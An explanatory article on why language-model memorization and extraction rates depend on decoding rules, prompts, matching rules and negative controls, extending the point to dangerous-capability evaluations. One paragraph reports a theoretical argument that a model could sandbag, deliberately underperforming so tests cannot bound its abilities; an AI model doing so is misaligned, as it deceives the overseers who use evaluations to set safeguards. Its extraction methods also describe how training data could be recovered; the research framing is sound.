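# Why measured extraction rates depend on the elicitation method, and how to report them

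## What an extraction rate measures

An extraction rate is the percentage of cases in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reproduces material from its training data. The material is usually text, such as a page of a novel, a news article or somebody's personal details. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities similarly measure how often a model completes a hazardous task, such as finding a software flaw an attacker could use. Litigants cite extraction research in copyright cases, and developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a new model needs.

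Both kinds of number vary widely with how the tester prompts the model. Some estimates of the share of training text that language models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in the law article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, warn against reading such figures as general facts about AI. The figures are averages from specific extraction procedures, run on particular models and datasets.

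### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Cooper (2026) counts 50 tokens as roughly 37 English words in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Given a piece of text, called the prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the".

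The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the model generates the whole passage about once in 200 tries, compared with three times in five if every token has a probability of 0.99.

A decoding rule turns the model's probability distributions into text by repeatedly picking a token, appending it and running the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so one prompt normally gives one output, though different hardware or numerical precision can change which token ranks first. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same model may continue "Harry" with "Potter" in one run and "Truman" in the next.

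People use these models in several forms, and the form affects the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers usually produce them. They first pre-train a model on an enormous body of data, which yields a base model that mostly continues whatever text it receives. They then refine it through post-training, often into an instruction-tuned model that answers questions as a chatbot does. Finally, they build a product around one or more models, with a chat interface, web access and perhaps filters that block certain inputs or outputs. For example, ChatGPT is a product built around models such as GPT-5.

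Cooper notes that chatbot models tend not to emit training text under the standard extraction procedures, though other methods can get around this. A product can also withhold a passage that its model's weights encode, because a filter blocks the output. The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which is widely used in the memorization literature, went through some post-training without becoming a chatbot, and Lemley and Cooper call it a "non-chatbot model".

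### Memorization and extraction

Memorization means that the weights encode a specific piece of training text, so that the model gives this text unusually high probability. Extraction means that the model reproduces memorized text in its output. Cooper therefore describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model may have memorized text that no practical prompt will make it reproduce. Researchers can't yet locate a specific paragraph in the weights, so they mostly study memorization through extraction, which makes it easy to confuse the two.

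Extraction results can differ greatly between two novels in the same model's training data. When Lemley, Cooper and their collaborators gave Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. Simple measures of textual similarity gave a 99.2% match, and most of the differences were in formatting or were American spellings where the reference copy had British ones. They then tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, but prompts of various lengths produced nothing close to the original. The output did name the book's hero, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. The weights therefore encode something about *Sandman Slim*, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they also encode its sentences.

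*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gap between memorization and extraction for one book, *The Da Vinci Code*. It computes the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to overlapping 50-token passages of the book, each given the 50 tokens before it. A passage counts as memorized if its probability is higher than any the model assigns to passages from a newer Dan Brown novel, published after the model's training data ended. By that standard, the model has memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% of the book is in passages that would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Much of the rest has probabilities so low that no realistic amount of sampling would produce it.

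### The five parts of an extraction procedure

Researchers have tried to extract text in many ways, such as giving a model the start of a passage or using automated search to find strange-looking prompts that make the model output the passage. Cooper and colleagues argue that all these methods share five parts, and they define an extraction procedure as one fixed choice for each part.

| Part | What it settles | Some of the options |
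|---|---|---|
| Model | Which weights the researcher tests | Base model; instruction-tuned model; fine-tuned copy |
| Decoding rule | How the next token gets picked | Greedy; sampling from the whole vocabulary; sampling from the 40 most probable tokens |
| Prompt selection | Which prompts the researcher tries for each target | The 50 tokens before the target; all its natural prefixes; prompts from an adversarial search |
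| Score | How easily the target comes out | 1 or 0 for an exact match; the probability of an exact match; the probability of a near-verbatim match |
| Verification | When a score supports a claim of memorization | Any exact match; a score higher than comparable unseen text reaches |

The most common test, discoverable extraction, makes the plainest choice at nearly every step. The researcher takes a passage from the training data, prompts the model with its opening, decodes greedily, and scores 1 if the output matches the rest and 0 if it doesn't. Cooper and colleagues ran this test on OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that corpus. With a 50-token opening as the prompt, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages. It produced the next 50 for 0.74%. That is a tenfold difference between two tests that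 share a model, a decoding rule and a set of prompts, and neither number has a better title to be "the" extraction rate of OLMo 2. (The 10-token figure also includes some good guesses, which is a separate problem.)

The five parts determine the score of a single target. An extraction rate averages over many targets, so it also depends on which texts the researcher picked and how long they were. A rate for famous novels may have little bearing on a rate for random web pages.

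Prompt selection can also change the measured extraction rate substantially. A researcher who tries several prompts per target has to combine the scores, and one option is to keep the highest. Under that rule, adding prompts can raise a target's score but never lower it, so a researcher who adds more of them will report at least as much extraction from the same model.

Without verification, an extraction rate can include text the model never memorized. Cooper and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat a given text word for word. It did so for 70.1% of passages from its training data, which could be mistaken for a very high extraction rate. But it also did so for 70.6% of passages written after its training data ended. This second test is a negative control (the same procedure run on text the model can't have memorized), and it shows that the model was copying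 from the prompt.

A statement such as "this model memorizes 1% of its training data" is incomplete without the elicitation method used to measure the rate. Two laboratories using different methods can report different rates for the same model without either having made a mistake.

### From memorized text to hazardous skills

Elicitation is the general term for drawing out what a model has stored or can do. It covers prompting, repeated sampling, tools and fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Cooper and colleagues wrote their definition for text, but it also applies fairly well to hazardous capabilities. The target becomes success at a task. The model may be the released version or a copy the tester has trained not to refuse. Prompt selection also covers the choice of tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and act over many steps. The score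 might be the share of tasks solved within a set number of attempts, and verification is the argument that connects that share to a claim about the skill.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) reach a matching conclusion about capabilities. They argue that a claim about what a model can do, made without stating how the tester elicited it, is really a claim about "a testing configuration". They audited 18,574 records of papers that evaluate language models and found basic omissions. Many recent models can work through intermediate steps before answering. Users can often switch this mode on or off, and it can change results a lot. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclosed which setting the researchers had used.

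The distinction between memorization and extraction has a counterpart in capability evaluation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The scare quotes are in the original and mark the difficulty of saying what trying means for a machine. The framework separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully, so a system may perform poorly at something it has the competence to do.

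The analogy becomes weaker when there is no known string to look for. A short program can compare a model's output with a page of *Harry Potter*, but there is no single original for a working attack on a computer system, because many different programs might succeed. Someone has to write a grader that recognises success, and the grader can accept failures or reject successes. The tester also cannot compute the exact probability of success, as one can for a single known passage, and so usually runs the model many times and counts the successes.

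A more serious problem is that the evaluator's help may teach the model what it was meant to bring out. Someone fine-tuning a model to bring out a memorized book can keep that book out of the fine-tuning data, so if the model then produces long stretches of it, they must come from earlier training. It's much harder to keep a skill out of a dataset meant to elicit it, since worked examples of hacking, for instance, may well teach the model to hack.

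Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose counting training as elicitation if it makes behaviour more frequent that the model could already produce in practice, and as creation if it enables behaviour that the model could not. They need the qualifier "in practice" because a language model gives some tiny probability to a vast range of token sequences, so strictly speaking it could already produce nearly anything. They call the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice its accessible support. Some of these behaviours appear under ordinary sampling, others appear only after many attempts, and those at the edge of the set require a series of improbable steps.

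A big gain in score needn't mean a new skill. When training rewards good outputs while holding the model close to its original state, the optimum multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the output's reward and β is the strength of the pull back towards the original model. An output that starts out a million times less probable than its rival becomes as probable once its reward is higher by about 13.8 β, since 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. If β is small, a small difference in reward can therefore make a behaviour nobody had ever observed routine. But if the starting probability is zero, no finite reward will raise it, and the model has to learn the behaviour some other way, such as from a stronger model's demonstrations.

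The distinction between eliciting a skill and creating it is less sharp than the equation suggests. Li and Liu say that accessible support depends on the base model, the decoding policy, the evaluation signal and the compute budget. Whether fine-tuning elicited a skill or created it therefore depends partly on how hard anyone had looked for the skill beforehand. This may matter less for a safety evaluation than for science, because if an attacker could cheaply run the same fine-tuning, the danger exists either way.

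### Why failure proves less than success

A model that writes out 300 pages of a novel from a short snippet has memorized the novel, even if it later fails to do it again. The test does have to be well controlled, so that copying from the prompt doesn't count as success. Failure is much weaker evidence. Cooper and colleagues build this asymmetry into their definition, under which they either claim memorization or make no claim. They write that missing the threshold is no evidence against memorization. This seems slightly too strong as a general principle, because failure under a procedure that nearly always succeeds on memorized text should count as some evidence. But nobody knows how often a procedure misses memorized text, because nobody has an independent list of what a large model has memorized.

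When a test measures a capability, the model may also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability, but not an upper bound unless the model cooperates. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can also behave exactly like a model without the ability. Stronger elicitation doesn't help with such a model, though a more discerning evaluator might. The result shows that a model could sandbag in this way but doesn't indicate how often real models do.

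This matters more for safety work than for copyright. A rights holder is mostly looking for a successful extraction, and one long verbatim passage is strong evidence. A developer arguing that a model is safe to release often needs evidence that the model can't do something. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their capabilities, using about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. It also concedes that there will always be some way to improve the score, so there is no clear point at which the tester has done enough.

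## Greedy decoding and repeated sampling

Most published extraction rates come from discoverable extraction, the one-attempt test described earlier. The test usually splits a 100-token training passage into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The model receives the prefix as its prompt and generates 50 tokens by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 match the suffix.

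The extraction rate is the share of passages that count as extracted. The prefix and continuation lengths are set by convention. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) mention earlier work with prefixes of up to 500 tokens in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, while the developers of Pythia, a family of open research models, set both lengths to 32 tokens.

The greedy decoding test is popular mostly because it takes little compute. It needs one generation and one string comparison per passage, so a developer can run it on a million passages, and anyone who repeats it should get nearly the same answer. Another argument for greedy decoding is that sampling makes output more varied, so it might stray from the training text. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others that argues this. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating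 near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, describe greedy decoding as a low-compute proxy for finding a high-probability continuation, but it is an unreliable proxy.

### Use in model reports

Google published at least three audits of this kind in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, on a family of models with downloadable weights, uses a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. It also lists earlier reports that published such rates, including those for PaLM, Gemini and Llama 3. *Gemini 2.5* applies the same lengths to over 700,000 training documents. *VaultGemma* applies them to about a million samples and reports no detectable memorization. VaultGemma is a small model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training sequence can influence the weights.

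The Gemma 3 and VaultGemma reports don't specify a decoding rule where they describe the test. They refer to earlier reports for the method, and a reader has to know that greedy decoding is customary.

Reports from 2026 are less consistent. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no extraction rate and says only that the developers filtered the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation". *Mimir* (2026), which describes a model with fewer than two billion parameters, keeps the 50-token prefixes but changes what counts as a hit. Its audit searches each output for text from anywhere in 141 million training documents, and it adds 1,000 ordinary prompts that don't aim at any passage. With the prefixes, it found verbatim spans of 50 tokens or more from between 0.0002% and 0.015% of documents, depending on the data source. These percentages aren't comparable with a rate per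 prompt, because the denominator is every document in the source and only 500 prompts targeted each source.

In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues still called discoverable extraction the standard metric in research and model-release reports. But the two release reports they cite as support are from 2024, so they are only weak evidence that the newest releases use it.

### How greedy decoding misses likely text

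Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable passage. Suppose a model has two options for its next token. Token A has a probability of 0.55 and its best continuation has a probability of 0.5, so the full passage has a probability of 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. Token B has a probability of 0.45 and its best continuation has a probability of 0.98, so the full passage has a probability of 0.45 × 0.98 = 0.441. If the training passage is the one that starts with B, greedy decoding misses it because it picks A.

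Greedy decoding picks A because A has a probability of 0.55 and B has 0.45, so it never generates the continuation after B. It misses the passage however often the researcher repeats the test. Sampling from the same model would produce the passage in about 441 of 1,000 runs.

Hayes and colleagues show an example of this in Pythia 12B. For one training passage, the model ranks the correct token first at each of the first 36 steps of the suffix, but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore picks a different token there, and its output diverges from the original. If it had picked the second-ranked token at that one step, it would have reproduced the whole suffix, because the correct token ranks first at every later step. The passage scores 0 under discoverable extraction, even though the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the suffix exactly when they sampled from the 40 most probable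 tokens.

The deviation can be trivial. In another of their examples, the prefix comes from a Wikipedia article on a Japanese handball player. The greedy output fails the exact-match test because it gives the year he competed at the Summer Olympics as 1984 instead of 1988. Sampling has a 9.09% chance of producing the correct version. A looser matching rule would count some of these cases as matches, but not those where the text continues differently after the first wrong token.

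### Computing the probability of a known passage

Since the researcher already knows the target, there is no need to wait for the model to produce it. The probability of the suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁, …, t₄₉)

To compute the probability of the suffix given the prefix, the researcher feeds both through the model together. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the researcher looks up the probability of the token that comes next in the passage. This technique, called teacher forcing, takes a single pass because the model doesn't generate anything. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because a product of 50 small numbers can become too small for the computer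 to store accurately.

Hayes and colleagues introduced this measure as probabilistic extraction. It takes about as much computation as the greedy test. A researcher who saves each token's log-probability can try other prefix and suffix lengths by summing a different range of them, whereas the greedy test needs a new generation for each new prefix.

Because the score is now a probability, counting extractions requires a threshold. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, or about one success per 1,000 prompts. Even this low threshold requires the tokens to have an average (geometric mean) probability of about 87% each, which is unusual for text a model hasn't memorized.

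Other researchers have since adopted the approach. The auditing toolkit *PrivacyGuard* (2025) runs both the greedy and the probabilistic test. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the probabilistic test to models that fill in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) compares suffix probabilities when the prefix is given alone and when it is given with its surrounding context.

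### From one attempt to many

A user who doesn't get the passage the first time can try again. Let p be the probability that one attempt produces the passage. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If we want this chance to be at least q, we can solve for the number of attempts:

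n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

For the Pythia passage with p = 16.2%, a 90% chance of success takes 14 attempts (13 give 89.95%). For a passage with p = 0.1%, a 95% chance takes 2,995 attempts. When p is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 95% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 14 | 17 | 40 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 688 |
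| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 6,905 |

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by brute force. They took 250 Wikipedia passages, had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations of each, and found that the observed success rates matched the computed ones. (The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator gives a model several attempts at a task.)

Some passages are so improbable that repeated sampling is very unlikely to produce them in practice. Cooper and colleagues find evidence of memorization in book passages with probabilities of 10⁻²¹ or lower. At 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing the passage requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if the model would almost certainly produce it within a stated query budget.

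The formula holds for a single passage, but it can be badly wrong when applied to the average probability over many passages. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports ten generations per prompt for a model called Comma, which produced the true next 50 tokens in 2.15% of generations. If every prompt had a 2.15% chance on each attempt, about 19.5% of prompts should have succeeded at least once in ten attempts, but only 3.1% did. Those prompts succeeded in about seven of their ten attempts on average. One has to apply the formula to each passage separately and then average the results.

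Extra attempts gave a similarly modest gain in a retest of VaultGemma. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, used about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public training corpus. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the suffixes exactly with one attempt, and 9.8% with the best of five sampled attempts. Choosing frequently repeated passages instead of a uniform sample produced a larger increase, from no detectable memorization to 7.6%. The privacy guarantee covers individual sequences, so it protects text that occurs many times less well.

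### How much greedy decoding missed in the Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues ran their main experiments on 10,000 examples from the Enron emails in the Pile. They used 50-token prefixes and suffixes and sampled from the 40 most probable tokens. For Pythia 2.8B, the greedy rate was 1.3%, while the highest rate sampling could reach with any number of attempts was 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Using repeated phone numbers, they also found that the gap widened for text that occurs more often in the training data.

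The 9.04% maximum is set partly by the decoding rule. Sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens gives a suffix zero probability if any of its tokens ranks 41st or lower at its position, which was true of roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 emails for Pythia 2.8B. If the researchers had sampled from the whole vocabulary, every suffix would have had a nonzero probability, and the maximum would have approached 100% with unlimited attempts.

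Even 500,000 attempts per email don't get close to the maximum extraction rate. With that many attempts, only 4.4% of the emails had at least a 90% chance of being extracted. That is more than three times the greedy rate, but the maximum is about seven times the greedy rate.

With this many attempts, the model might produce the text by chance. As a negative control, the researchers ran the same procedure on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that wasn't in the training data. After 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of those emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% for Enron. Most of the Enron result therefore seems to be memorization, although spam is not a perfect match for office correspondence.

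Greedy decoding can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same corpus, but under sampling GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts compared. This can happen because the greedy rate counts only suffixes in which every token ranks first, and a model may have few of those but many in which one or two tokens rank second. This is a problem for model reports, which use greedy rates mostly to show that a new model memorizes less than the previous one. The reversal doesn't show that any of those comparisons is wrong, and in the Pythia family both the greedy and sampled rates rise with model size.

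### When greedy decoding overstates extraction

The greedy rate can be too high for ordinary users, because many products use sampling and may almost never produce text that the greedy test counts as extracted. In the earlier example, each token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9. Sampling produces the passage about once in 200 attempts, but greedy decoding produces it every time, for a score of 1. If the probabilities are 0.6 instead, greedy decoding still scores 1, but sampling produces the passage less than once in 100 billion attempts.

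The Enron results show the same effect. Suppose an email counts as extracted only if it has at least a 50% chance of appearing within the allowed number of attempts. Hayes and colleagues find that it then takes about 17 attempts for Pythia 2.8B's sampled rate to reach its greedy rate of 1.3%, and about 169 if the required chance is 99.9%. With fewer than ten attempts and a strict requirement, the sampled rate is close to zero.

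Both results imply that about 1.3% of the emails had a chance of 4% or more per attempt, because a suffix with a 4% chance per attempt has a 50% chance of being generated within 17 attempts and a 99.9% chance within 169. Greedy decoding happens to have extracted the same share. More generally, the number of attempts and the required chance of success together set a minimum probability per attempt, and only that minimum determines which suffixes count as extracted. Two reports with different numbers of attempts may therefore use the same minimum, and it would help readers if both stated it.

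Which rate is more useful depends on who is using it. A company that limits each user to a few queries may care about the chance of extraction per attempt. Someone trying to recover a credit card number can keep sampling and check each candidate elsewhere, so even a small chance per attempt may be enough. For this reason, Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend a single threshold.

### Temperature and top-k sampling

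Sampling isn't one method, and its settings move the rate too. Temperature, usually written T, controls how strongly sampling favours the top-ranked tokens. The model first computes a score yᵥ for each token v, and the probability of that token is

exp(yᵥ/T) / Σᵤ exp(yᵤ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures increase the lead of the top-ranked token, and as T approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution.

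Lowering the temperature can greatly increase the probability of generating a memorized passage. In the earlier example, each of the suffix's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, so the whole suffix has a probability of about 0.5% at T = 1. If a single rival token has the remaining 0.1 at each step, lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 raises each correct token's probability to about 0.988 and the suffix's to about 54%.

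But this only works if the correct tokens rank first. In the example with tokens A and B, where the target starts with the second-ranked token, the same change lowers the target's probability from 0.441 to about 0.40, and at very low temperatures it falls to zero. Raising the temperature to 2 also lowers the probability, to about 0.42 (again assuming one rival at each step), because the first token becomes more likely but the near-certain continuation becomes less so.

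Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 1, it is greedy decoding. A small k makes a suffix more likely if each of its tokens is among the top k at its step, and impossible otherwise.

Hayes and colleagues tested several values of k on the Enron emails with Pythia 2.8B. When they allowed one attempt and required only a 10% chance of success, k = 2 gave a rate of about 1.5%, a little above the greedy rate. Under the same conditions, k = 40 and k = 80 gave lower rates than greedy decoding, but they overtook it with more attempts. The researchers found much the same pattern for temperature and for nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. No setting was best throughout, so reports should state the temperature and cut-off next to any sampled rate. Both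 settings adjust the same model outputs, so a researcher who has those outputs can recompute the rate for other settings with little computation.

### When the API hides the probabilities

All of this requires the token probabilities. Anyone can get them for a model with downloadable weights, but people usually use closed models through an API, which takes a prompt and returns text, often without the probabilities needed here. Without them, an outsider has to sample repeatedly and count the successes.

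Counting successes works well for likely passages, but unlikely ones need many more samples. If the probability of success is 1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate that it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Estimating a probability of 0.1% reliably takes about 100,000 samples, which would give around 100 successes and a typical relative error of 10%. Doing this for 10,000 passages would take a billion generations, whereas reading the probabilities directly would take 10,000 forward passes.

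A run with no successes gives only an upper limit on the probability of extraction. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the probability is probably below 0.1%, but it could be 1 in 10,000 or 10⁻²¹. An outsider also has to sample again to estimate the probability at another temperature, because they have no scores to rescale. The developer of a closed model can read the probabilities for its own training data, so it could publish probabilistic rates using about as much compute as the greedy ones.

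## What counts as a match, and how to rule out a good guess

The greedy test and probabilistic extraction, as described so far, both require all 50 tokens of the suffix to match. This rule rejects a copy that differs from the original by a single space. It can also accept text that the model never memorized but that is short or formulaic enough to guess. Researchers allow a few differences to catch near misses, and they run the same procedure on text the model can't have seen to account for good guesses.

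### Near-verbatim matching

Cooper and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. After a 50-token prefix from the novel, Llama 1 13B, an older Meta model, has a 14.31% chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different continuation with a probability of 14.77%, and another close variant has a probability of 6.71%. Most readers would take all three continuations for the same passage, and together they have a probability of about 36%.

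A near-verbatim match is an output that differs from the target by no more than a stated number of edits. Hamming distance counts the positions where two texts differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Suppose a model leaves out the third token of a 50-token passage, reproduces the rest, and adds one extra token at the end. Every token after the missing one shifts one position earlier, so the Hamming distance can be as high as 48. The Levenshtein distance is only 2, because inserting the missing token and deleting the extra one restores the original. Cooper and colleagues mostly use Levenshtein distance and allow up to five edits in 50 tokens.

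With greedy decoding this is easy, since there is only one output to compare with the target. For probabilistic extraction, the researcher needs the total probability of all the continuations that are close enough:

P(near match | prefix) = Σ P(v | prefix), summed over every continuation v within five edits of the suffix

Teacher forcing gives each term in a single pass, but there are too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two positions. About 7 × 10²⁸ differ in at most five, and insertions and deletions add more. Almost all of these texts, such as a version with "jazz" in place of "the", have practically no chance of appearing. Repeated sampling avoids the enumeration, but for unlikely passages it needs the very large numbers of attempts worked out earlier.

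### Constrained beam search

Beam search is a decoding method that follows several partial texts at once. Cooper and colleagues adapted it to find the likely near matches and skip the rest. Their version follows 20 partial texts and considers only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so its probabilities are the same as those under top-k sampling with k = 40. It works like this:

1. The model reads the prefix, and the search starts one continuation for each of the 40 most probable next tokens.
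2. The search keeps the 20 continuations with the highest total probability and drops the others.
3. It extends each of these 20 by its own 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and again keeps the best 20.
4. After the 50th token it keeps all 800 candidates, with the exact probability of each.
5. The researcher picks out the candidates within five edits of the target and adds up their probabilities.

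The total is a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability, because it includes only some of the matching continuations. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples, and repeating it gives the same answer. For one *Gatsby* passage on Llama 2 7B, the bound was about 1%, which was 89.4% of the average estimate from runs of 10,000 samples. Twenty ordinary samples produced no match. For the Llama 1 passage above, the bound is 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text.

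Such a narrow search can find most of the probability because a likely passage must use highly ranked tokens at almost every step. A token ranked second or lower has a probability of at most 1/2, so a continuation with ten such tokens has a probability of at most (1/2)¹⁰, just under 0.1%. Any 50-token continuation that reaches the usual 0.1% threshold therefore contains at most nine of them.

The search can still miss a matching continuation that starts with an unlikely token, because it may drop the continuation before reaching its more probable tokens. If this happens to every matching continuation, the bound is zero even though the passage is extractable. A variant also drops any partial text that can no longer finish within five edits of the target, which leaves more room for those that can and often gives a tighter bound. But the researcher then has to fix the distance measure and the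 tolerance in advance.

### How much the matching rule moves the rate

Cooper and colleagues compared the methods on OLMo 2 32B, using 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the model's training data. For the probabilistic rows, a passage counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%.

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic extraction | 1.42% | 2.57% |

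Allowing five edits raises the greedy rate slightly more than switching to probabilistic extraction does, and making both changes roughly quadruples it. The probabilistic rates are lower bounds, since they come from beam search. On 5,000 Wikipedia passages that postdate the training data, the rates stayed close to zero, so the looser rule doesn't seem to let in many guesses. (The same greedy exact test gave 0.74% in the OLMo experiment described earlier. That experiment used a different sample of Wikipedia passages, and a gap this small could easily be chance.)

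Exact matching can also hide how much memorization grows with model size. In *The Great Gatsby*, 76 passages reach the 0.1% threshold for Llama 2 7B only if near matches count. For Llama 2 70B, the number is 1,606, and in 1,289 of those passages the exact text cannot appear under top-40 sampling because at least one of its tokens ranks below 40th. The near matches often differ only trivially from the exact text. In one case, the only difference is whether a space follows a dash, and the probability of a near match is 77.7%.

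Cooper and colleagues suggest that the models may have trained on several editions of the novel. If so, the "exact" text is whichever edition the researcher picked as the reference. They found a slightly different pattern on Wikipedia, where the larger OLMo models put a little more of their probability on the exact wording. So no fixed factor converts an exact rate into a near-verbatim one.

### Why short matches are weak evidence

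Ten tokens are about seven English words. Given the opening of an article on a footballer, a good language model may well continue with "is a professional footballer who plays as a", even if the article was not in its training data. It is much less likely to guess 50 tokens in a row.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens. They repeated the greedy test of OLMo 2 32B described earlier, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2024, after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

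| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the 10-token rate is thus what we would expect for text the model had never seen. A match of this length is therefore weak evidence by itself, though we can't tell from the comparison which matches are guesses. At 50 tokens, the floor comes from a single passage that was meant to be unseen but contains older text that was probably in the training data.

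Even shorter suffixes make the test nearly useless. When the model had to predict only one token, it was correct for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the unseen ones. Some researchers nonetheless count as few as five consecutive words as extraction, a practice that Cooper and colleagues dispute.

Some long texts are easy to predict, so requiring a long match doesn't rule out every good guess. A model can count from 1 to 100 or keep repeating "I love you" without having memorized a particular document that does so. The 50-token convention makes correct guesses rare in ordinary prose, but only a comparison with unseen text shows how rare they are for a given kind of text.

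### The matched comparison

Researchers had already run negative controls, such as comparing Enron emails with spam, but mostly to check informally that the rate on unseen text was low. In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues proposed using the controls to decide how high a score must be to support a claim of memorization.

The researcher first fixes the whole extraction procedure and chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, the chance of calling an unseen passage memorized. The researcher then collects control passages that resemble the test passages in source, format and length but can't have been in the training data. For Wikipedia, these might come from entries written after the training data was collected. The researcher scores the controls and the test passages in the same way, sets a threshold from the control scores, and claims memorization only for test passages that score above it.

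Suppose there are 999 controls and the acceptable false-positive rate is 1%. The formula for the rank of the control that sets the threshold is

K = ⌊α × (N + 1)⌋ = ⌊0.01 × 1,000⌋ = 10

where α is the false-positive rate, N is the number of controls, and the brackets mean rounding down. The researcher sorts the control scores from highest to lowest and takes the tenth. If the tenth-highest score is a probability of 0.002%, a passage with a probability of 0.005% counts as memorized. A passage with 0.001% doesn't, and neither does one with exactly 0.002%, because a tie isn't enough.

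Requiring the test passage to score above the tenth-highest control gives a 1% false-positive rate. If the passage is unseen, its score is another draw from the same pool as the controls, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It beats the tenth-highest control only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 10 in 1,000 chance.

Statisticians call this a conformal test. It works for any shape of score distribution, which is useful because extraction scores are extremely uneven. Under top-40 sampling, 89.6% of the 50-token Wikipedia controls scored exactly zero. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 999 controls, the lowest possible false-positive rate is 0.1%, reached by setting the threshold at the highest control score. A rate of 0.01% would require 9,999 controls.

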